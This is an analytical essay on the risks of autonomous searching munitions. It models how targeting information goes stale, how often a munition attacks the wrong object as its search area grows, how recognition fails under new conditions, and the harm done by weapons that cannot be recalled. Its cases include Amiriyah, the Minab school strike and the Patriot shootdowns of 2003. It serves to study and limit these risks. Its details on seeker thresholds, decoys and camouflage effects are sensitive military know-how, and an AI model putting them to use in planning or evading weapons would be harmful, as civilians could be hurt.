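At a 5% tolerance, the validity period is about a twentieth of the average time between relevant changes. The National Academies describe targets such as mobile missile launchers that come out of hiding for only a few minutes. If they stay out for five minutes on average, a sighting stays valid for about 15 seconds. A building whose use changes once every 20 years on average can stay on a target list for about a year before somebody has to check it again.

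If the rate of one change every five hours applied to the invented mission, the authorisation would be out of date before the launch, because planning alone takes 20 minutes. The chance of a relevant change would be 9% by the time the munition arrived and 18% by the time it struck. A second drone pass just before launch would cut the chance on arrival to 3%, because the information would be only nine minutes old. The munition would then have about six minutes left to search.

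An attack usually depends on several facts, and if these change independently, their rates of change add up. If the vehicles leave once every ten hours on average, and civilians arrive once every ten hours on average, then one of these changes happens every five hours on average. The fastest-changing fact matters most, but a commander who considers only that one will set the validity period too long.

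Staff can estimate h by counting changes in earlier surveillance. Eight changes in 40 hours of footage give a rate of 0.2 per hour. The rate is harder to estimate from footage that shows no changes, because it could still be well above zero. Even at 0.3 changes per hour, about one ten-hour recording in 20 would show none. A cautious planner with ten quiet hours of footage should therefore allow for a rate that high, which makes the validity period only about ten minutes. To rely on an observation for a full hour on the same basis, staff would need about 58 hours of footage without a relevant change, and few armies can watch an ordinary target for that long.

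### When the rate itself changes

The formula assumes that the rate is constant, that one change does not make another more likely, and that the attack causes no changes. In war, all three assumptions are often false.

Daily routines are the easiest problem to correct for. Suppose a site averages 4.8 relevant changes a day, or one every five hours, but all of them happen in the two hours when a nearby school opens and closes. During those hours the rate is 2.4 per hour, and the chance of a change during a 15-minute delay is 45%, compared with almost zero at three in the morning. Staff who know the routine can use the rate for the hours in which the weapon will fly and search, instead of the daily average.

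An evacuation is much harder to allow for because it breaks the routine. An order to leave a town can fill the roads within an hour, and families may spend the night in buildings that were empty the day before. Surveillance from the previous week would be of little use in predicting these changes. An evacuation also affects many places at once. If an army had 50 weapons in the air, most of their authorisations could go out of date together, which would almost never happen if each site changed independently.

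The enemy may also move because it expects an attack. According to the National Academies, reports from the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 1999 Kosovo campaign indicate that both adversaries knew how long the attackers' daily planning cycle took and when satellites and drones would pass overhead. They moved tanks, lorries and missile batteries several hundred metres before the expected strikes. A constant rate badly underestimates this risk, because the enemy chose to move between the last observation and the strike.

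Any earlier estimate of how quickly knowledge of the target goes out of date no longer holds after the first explosion, because drivers abandon their vehicles, people run for cover and rescuers arrive. If a second weapon is due to strike the same place a few minutes later, its authorisation depends on information that the first explosion has already made out of date.

### Two buildings full of civilians

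On 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, American aircraft dropped two laser-guided bombs on a concrete shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. The bombs killed hundreds of civilians, more than 400 by the most widely cited count. US officials said that Iraq had turned the shelter into a military command post and that they had not known families were sleeping there. Iraq denied any military use. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the Pentagon knew the building had been a civil defence shelter during the Iran–Iraq war and had given no warning that it now considered the building a target.

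According to the American account, planners acted on one change in the building's use but missed another. The bombs took only seconds to fall, so a shorter flight would have made no difference. The planners lacked recent information about who was inside, which pictures of the roof could not provide. Planners therefore have to record when each relevant fact was last observed. A drone may have filmed a building five minutes ago, while the last reliable report about its occupants is a month old or there has never been one.

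On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials say they killed more than 150 people, including around 120 schoolchildren. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe US forces were responsible. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the US relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site without adequately verifying it or updating its targeting information. The mission found no evidence of military use and called the strike an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime.

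The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the navigation worked and the choice of target was wrong. The US government rejects the mission's report and has not released the findings of the Pentagon's own investigation.

Accounts of why the school was on a target list come mostly from unnamed officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, says that US databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the military compound by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures a year later. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database.

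The article also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is a little odd, since images from 2019 should have shown what the commercial images did. In all the accounts, though, the information was years out of date.

There were later chances to catch the error. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says that staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update the main database. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which relays CNN, the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated, and commanders approved some strikes that relied on those records anyway to save time. Some staff reportedly expected Maven, an AI system that combines targeting data, to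 detect old or conflicting information. Its maker, Palantir, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to a place people have chosen, so this was not a failure of an autonomous weapon. But an autonomous weapon depends on the same kind of records if its users rely on them to decide where it may search. The information used at Minab would have seemed a few hours old at most if its age was counted from the launch, and fairly recent if counted from the last review of the file, but the images were about seven years old. If buildings like this one change use once in 20 years on average, there was a 30% chance that its use had changed since the images were taken.

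The number of targets also matters. The US hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to Zee News. If planners accept a 5% chance that something relevant has changed at each of 1,000 targets, they should expect changes at about 50 of them. To reduce that to one, they would have to accept only a 0.1% chance per target. Their information could then be no more than about a week old, even for buildings that change use only once in 20 years.

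## How many wrong objects a searching weapon may meet

A munition that searches for a target also examines everything else its sensor passes over. Every lorry, tractor or shed that resembles the target is another object it could attack by mistake. The risk of a wrong attack therefore grows with the ground covered, even if the recognition software works equally well throughout the search.

Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out the mathematics in the early 2000s, when American military laboratories were developing munitions that would search wide areas by themselves. They mainly wanted to know how often such a munition would succeed. A munition with one warhead is used up once it attacks the wrong object, so they treated wrong attacks as a cause of failure. Their formulas also give the chance of a wrong attack.

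### The rate of wrong attacks

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, uses the term "false target" for anything that could fool the recognition software, for instance because its size and shape are similar. These objects are called lookalikes here. If d is the number of lookalikes per square kilometre, and b is the chance that the munition attacks one when it meets it, then

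a = d × b

is the average number of wrong attacks per square kilometre, if the munition could carry on after each one.

For the invented mission, suppose there are 0.05 lookalikes per square kilometre, or one in every 20 square kilometres, and the munition attacks 2% of those it meets. Then a is 0.001 wrong attacks per square kilometre, or one per 1,000 square kilometres.

The area searched, A, is the speed times the width of the sensor's strip times the search time, or 100 square kilometres an hour for the invented munition. If the lookalikes are scattered at random, the chance of avoiding a wrong attack falls with area just as the chance of no change at a fixed site falls with time, so

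P(at least one wrong attack) = 1 − exp(−a × A)

If there is no true target in the area, an hour's search carries a 10% risk of a wrong attack, and a four-hour search over four times the area carries a 33% risk.

### One warhead and one target

Now suppose that one of the military vehicles is still in the search area, equally likely to be anywhere in it, and that the munition recognises the vehicle with probability p when it reaches it. The munition has only one warhead, so it can attack the vehicle only if it has not already attacked something else.

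If the munition searches an area x before reaching the vehicle, the chance that it has made no wrong attack by then is exp(−a × x). Averaging this over every possible position of the vehicle, from x = 0 to x = A, gives (1 − exp(−a × A)) / (a × A). Multiplying by the chance of recognition gives

P(attacks the target) = p × (1 − exp(−a × A)) / (a × A)

The munition attacks nothing if it fails to recognise the vehicle and rejects every lookalike, which has a probability of (1 − p) × exp(−a × A). In all remaining cases it attacks a wrong object. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) derives the same results in a form that also allows conditions to vary during the flight.

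With p = 0.8 the invented munition performs as follows:

| Search time | Area (square km) | Attacks the target | Wrong attack | No attack | Wrong attack if no target is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50 | 78% | 3% | 19% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 100 | 76% | 6% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 200 | 73% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 400 | 66% | 21% | 13% | 33% |

With the same software, the chance of success falls by 10 percentage points between one hour and four, while the chance of a wrong attack more than triples. Among searches that end in a strike, the share that hit the wrong object rises from 7% to 24%.

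The figures in the last column are higher because a correct attack ends the search before the munition reaches the remaining lookalikes. If the military vehicles have driven away, no correct attack can end the search. The munition is therefore most likely to hit something else when the commander's information is out of date.

Jacques found that, for a 50-square-kilometre search, the chance of success begins to drop quickly once a exceeds 0.01 per square kilometre. But at that rate, with p still at 0.8, the chance of a wrong attack is already 25%, so an air force that tracked only how often its munitions hit their targets would be late to notice the wrong attacks.

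### When the extra ground holds more targets

In the table, a larger area contains more lookalikes but still only one target. Suppose instead that targets are spread over the whole area, with an average of one per 100 square kilometres, and that the commander has authorised attacks on any of them. In an hour's search, the munition has a 53% chance of attacking a target and a 7% chance of attacking a lookalike. In four hours, these chances rise to 86% and 11%. The risk of a wrong attack levels off at about 11% because a long enough search almost always ends in an attack, and eight in nine attacks are on a target.

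A long search over a battlefield full of enemy armour is therefore less risky than a search of the same length for one missing vehicle. A commander who relies on this needs good evidence that the additional ground contains targets.

The risk is harder to estimate when a weapon searches the same ground repeatedly. If the lookalikes are parked and the software rejected them on the first pass, it may well reject them again, so later passes add little risk. On a busy road, the weapon meets new vehicles on each pass, so four hours over one area may be nearly as risky as four hours over fresh ground.

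### Making the munition more selective

The error rates depend partly on the threshold for attack. Recognition software scores how closely an object matches the target profile, and the munition attacks if the score exceeds that threshold. A higher threshold makes the munition reject more lookalikes, but also more true targets.

Kish and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a search expected to meet 25 lookalikes. With the threshold that gave the best chance of success, the munition attacked the target in 53.5% of cases and a lookalike in 31.8%. When they capped wrong attacks at 20%, success fell only to 48.3%. Over a hundred missions, the stricter threshold would prevent nearly 12 wrong attacks but also about five successful ones.

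They also let the threshold change during the flight. If only success counts, the best plan is to become less selective as time runs out and, by the end, to attack every object the sensor examines, which they call a "go for broke" tactic. As the planner accepts less risk of wrong attacks, the best plan gets closer to a constant threshold. Changing the threshold in flight improved the chance of success by at most 3.4%, a small gain given that it makes the munition's behaviour in its last minutes much harder for a commander to predict.

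### Where the numbers come from

Engineers can estimate p and b in captive flight tests, in which an aircraft carries the sensor over real ground and the software records what it would have attacked. According to Jacques, the density of lookalikes also has to reflect the terrain and the target type. For example, he writes that a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will produce far fewer wrong attacks than a search for a command van around a motorway junction.

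Testers can also measure false alarms per unit of area directly. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a US Office of Naval Research competition in which software searched for unexploded ordnance on airfield runways. The organisers divided the number of false detections by the area of runway in the video, 4,270 square metres for each segment.

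Confirming a low error rate takes a lot of testing. For testers to be 95% confident that b is no higher than 2%, the software must assess about 150 lookalikes without a mistake. At one lookalike per 20 square kilometres, finding that many means searching 3,000 square kilometres, which takes 30 hours of flying. Testers can save time by parking lookalikes on a range, but then they choose what the software has to reject, and they may not think of everything it will meet in a war.

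Kish and colleagues write that planners can get the inputs from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, Rosario's 2007 thesis from the same institute, likewise takes the density of false targets from "readily available battlespace intelligence". This seems optimistic, since an order of battle lists enemy units and their equipment but not the number of civilian vehicles, such as farmers' lorries.

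An average density can also hide the dangerous part of a search area. Suppose 90 of the 100 square kilometres have the usual 0.05 lookalikes per square kilometre, but the other 10 lie on the edge of a town and have two per square kilometre. The munition would then meet about 25 lookalikes on average instead of five. If there is no true target, the extra lookalikes in that tenth of the area raise the risk of a wrong attack from 10% to 39%.

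A single figure of 2% also leaves out differences between objects. Jacques calculates the rate separately for each type of non-target and adds the results, and one rare type can make up most of the total. For example, a civilian may own a former army lorry of exactly the model the munition is looking for. The software would accept it about as often as a true target, or 80% of the time. One such lorry per 200 square kilometres raises *a* from 0.001 to 0.005, and the risk of a wrong attack in an hour's search from 6% to 25%. Better recognition would not help, because the software has identified the lorry correctly. Decoys raise the rate in a similar way, because an enemy builds them to match the target profile, but hitting an inflatable tank in an empty field harms nobody.

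### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Armies seldom publish error rates for weapons in service, so most public evidence comes from research software. This evidence suggests that results from one place may poorly predict results in another.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested image-recognition networks on radar pictures from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a dataset of 40 types of vehicle. Shaya trained a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil. On new pictures from those scenes, it named the right type 96.8% of the time. On pictures from a factory site, a city and woodland, it was right 22.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

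Much of the first score came from the background. With the vehicle blanked out of every picture, a network still identified the right type 75.6% of the time in the training scenes, from the surrounding ground alone. In the new scenes the background was misleading, and accuracy improved to 30.8% when the network was given only the vehicle.

Scores also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those used in training. Networks trained at one set of downward angles and tested at another scored 57% on average when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A munition that descends more steeply than its test aircraft did could therefore lose accuracy.

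Shaya also withheld pictures of some vehicle types at the test angle, while leaving the other types in. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network misclassified 89.5% of the pictures of the withheld types as one of the types it had been trained on at that angle. As a simple safeguard, he proposes comparing the viewing angle with the nearest angle in the reference library and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A munition without a radio link cannot send the image to an analyst, but its designers could make it hold fire instead.

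These figures do not translate directly into wrong attacks. Confusing two models of van among 40 is a much smaller mistake than taking a van for a missile launcher, and a munition only needs to distinguish targets from everything else. The experiments also used mainly one type of network, and all the vehicles were civilian. But the results still give good reason to doubt a value of b measured on a single test range.

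Camouflage causes a different kind of error. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on photographs of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They measured its average precision, a score out of 100 that drops when software misses objects, reports ones that are not there, or gets their type or position wrong. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, nets or special camouflage covers. Adding artificial camouflage to some training pictures raised the second score to 69.9. The camouflaged test set had only 303 pictures, mostly ground-level close-ups, in which vehicles are easier to detect than in the view from a munition.

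Camouflage probably lowers p more than it raises b. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the invented mission, the chance of success in an hour's search falls from 76% to 48%, while the risk of a wrong attack rises only from 6% to 7%. The larger danger is that a user disappointed by the results will lower the threshold to find more targets.

Weather and distance add to the difficulty. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from snowy Norway and rainy France. The detectors only had to distinguish people from vehicles, but the best had an average precision of close to 30, and all of them performed poorly on small objects seen from the air. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on aerial footage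 but worsened them on footage from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that capable systems still need training on military images from the conditions in which they will work. An army that has such images should get better results than these.

Damaged vehicles are another likely source of error. A burnt-out tank may still match the target profile, and a working tank may fail to match it if its gun is bent and its side plates are missing. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, lists changes in a target's shape, partly hidden targets and electronic jamming among the conditions a robust system has to handle.

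### The Jagvivek

On 12 December 1988, a US Navy F/A-18 fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at an old hulk during an exercise near Hawaii. The missile, which carried no explosive, instead hit the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek* and killed a crew member. The Navy said it had fired the missile close enough to the freighter's path for the seeker "to guide on it instead of the original target" (quoted in Deseret News, *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1*, 1988).

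The Navy had closed the range to merchant ships and announced the closure four days earlier. In the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), a Navy spokesman said the *Jagvivek* was in restricted waters and that checking the area thoroughly before firing was standard practice. The ship's captain said he had followed a course the missile range gave him, and that the range had told him he was clear of the area 40 minutes before the missile hit. The pilot could see neither ship when he fired.

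Whichever account is right, the launch was safe only if no other ships were in the area. A closed range should have a lookalike density of zero, so even a seeker that cannot tell a freighter from a hulk should be safe to use there. A single ship in the area made that assumption false. The accident happened even though a Harpoon flies for less than six minutes at the speed and range the newspaper gives.

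In a similar accident in May 2020, an Iranian frigate hit the support ship *Konarak* with an anti-ship missile during an exercise. *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (Dahlgren, 2020) reports that the *Konarak* had released the practice target and then stayed too close to it.

### When a sensor check near the target helps

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a weapon that uses sensors to find its target should make fewer mistakes than one that flies to fixed coordinates. The argument is strong for some uses, because a weapon sent to coordinates hits whatever is there, even if the target left an hour ago or someone entered the wrong coordinates. *Integrated Fire Support* (2004), a US defence study, concluded that attacking tanks, armoured personnel carriers and moving targets would require weapons with low-cost seekers and data links.

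Whether the sensor reduces wrong attacks depends on how the weapon uses it. The weapon can fly to a chosen place and strike only if the object there matches the target profile, or it can search for a target and strike the first match.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the target has left and a civilian vehicle has parked in its place. A weapon sent to the coordinates without a check hits the target 90% of the time and the civilian vehicle 10% of the time. A weapon with a veto, with p = 0.8 and b = 2%, hits the target 72% of the time and the civilian vehicle 0.2% of the time, and otherwise does not strike. Because a veto can only cancel strikes, adding one to the same launch cannot cause a wrong attack that the unchecked weapon would have avoided.

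A sensor that chooses the target can cause new errors. The *Jagvivek* was hit because the missile had a seeker, and a missile flying to the hulk's coordinates would have missed the ship. But a missile without a seeker would be of little use against a moving warship.

Whether a weapon whose sensor chooses the target is safer than the unchecked weapon depends on the size of the area it searches and what is in it. With the invented mission's figures for open country, it can search about 105 square kilometres before its risk of a wrong attack could exceed the unchecked weapon's 10%. In a town with 100 lookalikes per square kilometre, it reaches that point after about 0.05 square kilometres, a square roughly 230 metres on each side. A seeker will therefore usually make an attack safer if it corrects a small error in the target's position, but may make it much more dangerous if it searches a district.

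A second check can reduce the risk that a searching weapon attacks the wrong object. Jacques modelled two munitions that attack only if both identify an object as a target. Requiring agreement raised the chance of mission success from 20% to 49% when the rate of wrong attacks was high. But at a rate ten times lower, it reduced the chance from 72% to 70%, because the pair also rejected more true targets. The calculation assumes the two munitions make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if they use the same software.

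A check helps only if the sensor can detect what has changed. A heat sensor may detect that a tank has gone, but not that a headquarters has become a shelter. If the civilian vehicle in the target's place is a lorry of the same model, the check lets the attack proceed 80% of the time, and the risk of a wrong attack is 8%, only slightly below the 10% without a check. If the commander also trusts the sensor enough to launch on older information, with a 50% chance that the target has left, the risk rises to 40%.

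## What a mistake costs when the weapon cannot be recalled

In an hour's search, the hypothetical munition has a 5.8% chance of attacking the wrong object. The resulting harm depends on how many other weapons have the same fault and how soon a person can stop them. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the term "damage potential" for the damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. He treats this as the main difference between autonomous weapons and weapons that need a person's approval for each attack.

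### What recall changes

Scharre lists what damage potential depends on: the warhead and the kind of target, the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's reach and the time between failure and correction. He also wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in use at once. He gives no formula, but a rough upper limit is

D = n × k × h

where n is the number of weapons with the fault, k is the number of wrong attacks each can make before somebody stops it, and h is the average harm per attack. The value of k is the number of warheads, or the rate of attack multiplied by the time to correction, whichever is smaller.

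Suppose 50 drones each carry four missiles and can fire one every half hour. If their crews notice a fault and stop them within half an hour, each drone makes one wrong attack, or 50 in total. If nobody can reach the drones for eight hours, they fire all their missiles and make 200 wrong attacks. At two deaths per attack, the worst case rises from 100 deaths to 400.

A munition with one warhead can make only one wrong attack, and no recall can undo it. Recall can still reduce the number of wrong attacks by stopping munitions that have not yet attacked. If 50 faulty munitions are due to strike at regular intervals over an hour, and the crew needs 12 minutes after the first strike to notice the fault and recall the rest, about ten will strike, compared with all 50 if there is no radio link.

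Sometimes a person can also reduce the harm from a weapon that is about to strike. Scharre writes that in April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E guided a weapon by video towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

That crew was already watching, but correction takes much longer when people first have to work out that something is wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the operators were in the control room throughout, yet they took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, can stay in the air for a little over two and a half hours. A crew that took as long to understand a fault in its Harpies would have almost no flight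 time left to recall them.

Damage potential describes the worst case and leaves out how likely it is. An autonomous weapon that rarely fails could do less harm over a whole war than a person who often makes small mistakes. Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons may fail less often, but doubts that militaries can estimate the chance of a rare failure. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA staff's estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the higher estimates were closer. When estimates of the probability differ this much, a commander has good reason to limit the worst case as well.

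### Fifty weapons with the same flaw

If 50 munitions each have a 5.8% chance of a wrong attack, their commander should expect an average of 2.9 wrong attacks. That average is the same whether the munitions fail separately or together, but the range of likely outcomes is very different.

If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 munitions avoid a wrong attack is 0.942^50, or about 5%. If they share a single cause, so that either all of them fail or none do, the chance of no wrong attacks is 94.2% and the chance of 50 wrong attacks is 5.8%.

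| Outcome | Independent errors | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| No wrong attacks | 5% | 94.2% |
| At least one | 95% | 5.8% |
| Ten or more | 0.05% | 5.8% |
| All fifty | practically zero | 5.8% |

A cause of failure shared across munitions is hard to learn about from experience. If each operation has a 5.8% chance of at least one wrong attack, a commander has a 55% chance of carrying out ten operations without any, and may conclude that the munitions are extremely reliable.

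Recall is far more useful when errors have a common cause. If errors are independent, one wrong attack is no evidence that the other 49 munitions will also err, and recalling them all would prevent about three wrong attacks but also about 37 successful ones. If there is a common cause, the first wrong attack is a warning that every other munition may make the same error, and recalling them could prevent 49 more wrong attacks.

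Real weapons probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every munition fail, and that without the flaw each munition has a 4.8% chance of failing independently. The average is still 2.9 wrong attacks, so a test that measures only the average error rate would not reveal the 1-in-100 chance of 50 wrong attacks. Testers would have to vary the conditions and check whether errors occur together.

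Shared flaws are plausible because weapons of one type run the same software. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The designers obviously knew the line existed, but their tests had not shown how the software would react to it. An enemy can also make weapons fail together by hacking them or finding a decoy that fools them all. They can also fail together if crews take their search areas from the same outdated intelligence database.

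Scharre thinks people are less prone to mass failure because they differ, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. But one person can repeat a mistake several times. In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in what US Central Command called an apparent friendly-fire incident, as NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* reported. All six crew members survived. A single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down all three aircraft, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources.

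People also share training, orders and equipment, so their errors are not fully independent either, though they are probably much more independent than software errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

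At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The battery's crew fired, killing the two airmen aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, says the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

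About a day later, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. He destroyed the radar, but nobody died.

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, by Scharre's account, a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system from standby to ready to prepare for an engagement, but the battery was in automatic-fire mode, so it fired immediately. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why the missile had homed in on that aircraft.

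The British inquiry found many contributing causes of the first shootdown. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The army had trained its crews to fire early and to trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed link to headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

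The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, criticised the system as a whole. The encrypted identification system had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and nobody had fixed it. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), controllers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

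Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per observation of a friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But with about 60 batteries in the field, the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million such observations, the batteries shot down one friendly aircraft per million observations. A system with such a low error rate might easily pass its tests, but it would still kill people if friendly aircraft flew past it often enough.

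The British reviewers recommended an identification check with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of failure in the Tornado's identification equipment. The RAF was making these changes by May 2004. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft and more control by Patriot operators, with new software, displays and training. Scharre writes that the army has since corrected the faults and crews now practise similar scenarios to avoid trusting the system too readily.

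Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft even though people were supervising it. Scharre says that a person was in the loop both times. That description seems generous for the second case, since the operator apparently did not realise that switching the system to ready would fire a missile.

Supervision was more useful after each mistake than before it. The crews could stop firing, and within days the army could change how every battery operated. Scharre thinks an unsupervised Patriot would probably have shot down more aircraft the way it shot down the Tornado, because another friendly aircraft would eventually have approached without a working identification signal. Nobody can prove this, but the F-16 incident supports it, as do earlier exercises in which batteries repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft.

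A munition that cannot be recalled can make the same kind of error as the Patriot battery, but its crew cannot step in after launch. They would have to find problems like overly broad criteria, missing codes and faulty identification equipment beforehand. In 2003, investigators found most of these problems only after people had died.

### When friendly troops move forward

If friendly vehicles leave the launch point when the invented munition takes off, and drive the 15 km to its search area at 20 km/h, they arrive after 45 minutes. A munition set to search for an hour would still have 24 minutes left. Friendly military vehicles may also look more like the target than a farmer's lorry does, especially if both armies use the same models.

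The loss of the Tornado is good evidence that armies can fail to coordinate in this way. Its crew followed the published speed and height procedures for returning aircraft, but the people who wrote them had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were. The British inquiry recommended closer coordination between the organisations that plan and carry out air operations. CNA (2017), an American research organisation, warns that US military systems already work poorly together, which raises the risk of friendly fire, and that autonomous systems could make this worse.

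The closest precedent on the ground involves much simpler weapons than the invented munition. In the 1991 Gulf War, unexploded bomblets from American cluster munitions killed and injured American soldiers who advanced through areas their own side had attacked earlier. A searching munition might harm advancing troops in a similar way, though this is conjecture. In both cases, the weapon is still dangerous when the soldiers arrive, and the people who launched it cannot switch it off.

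### When a ceasefire begins

A ceasefire can make an otherwise correct attack wrong, because a commander's authorisation would not normally cover attacks after the fighting is supposed to stop. Suppose a ceasefire takes effect just as 50 of the invented munitions begin an hour's search beyond radio range, each with one military vehicle in its area. They would attack about 38 of those vehicles, all in violation of the ceasefire. Better recognition software would increase that number, because the munitions would identify more of the vehicles. These wrongful attacks would share a common cause, since the ceasefire changes the status of all the targets at once.

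Negotiators faced a similar problem when ships at sea were out of contact for months. The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, allowed for captures made before news of the peace could arrive. Ships could keep anything they captured within 12 days of ratification off most of the North American coast, and within 120 days in the most distant seas. The American warship *Peacock* still attacked and captured a British brig near Java about two weeks after the last deadline, although the brig's commander said the war was over.

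In a more recent example, the United States mined North Vietnam's ports in 1972, and the peace agreement of January 1973 required it to clear the mines, which took several months. These cases show that weapons and crews can remain dangerous after a war ends. The figure of 38 attacks is only an illustration.

Advance notice of a ceasefire can solve much of the problem. Negotiators signed the armistice of 1918 shortly after 5 a.m., and fighting on the Western Front officially stopped at 11. With nearly six hours' notice, an army could stop launching munitions that can fly for two and a half hours and let those already in the air finish before the deadline. If it had only half an hour's notice, some could still be in the air after the deadline.

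### When the enemy thinks a late strike was deliberate

If a weapon strikes after a ceasefire has begun, the government that launched it might truthfully say that it did so before the ceasefire and could not recall the weapon, but a government that had broken the ceasefire on purpose could say the same. Scharre describes a similar difficulty in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington, but he doubts they would have believed a denial. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction.

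In 1995, the Russian military mistook the launch of a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American nuclear attack. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear response before officers identified the rocket as harmless. The incident shows that a state can misread an isolated event, but because it was a false alarm about nuclear weapons, it doesn't show how a state would respond to a late strike on a few lorries.

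Wargames offer some evidence about autonomous systems, but it is mixed. In a game described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A munition that cannot receive a recall order is an extreme case of this problem, because it will attack regardless of what the two governments have said to each other since its launch.

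War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes experimental games in which some players learned that an aircraft shot down in a crisis was a drone and others that it had a crew. Using drones could lead to less escalation. But the comparison was about losing a drone, whereas a late strike may kill people on the other side. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that in crisis simulations from 2023, changing the level of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

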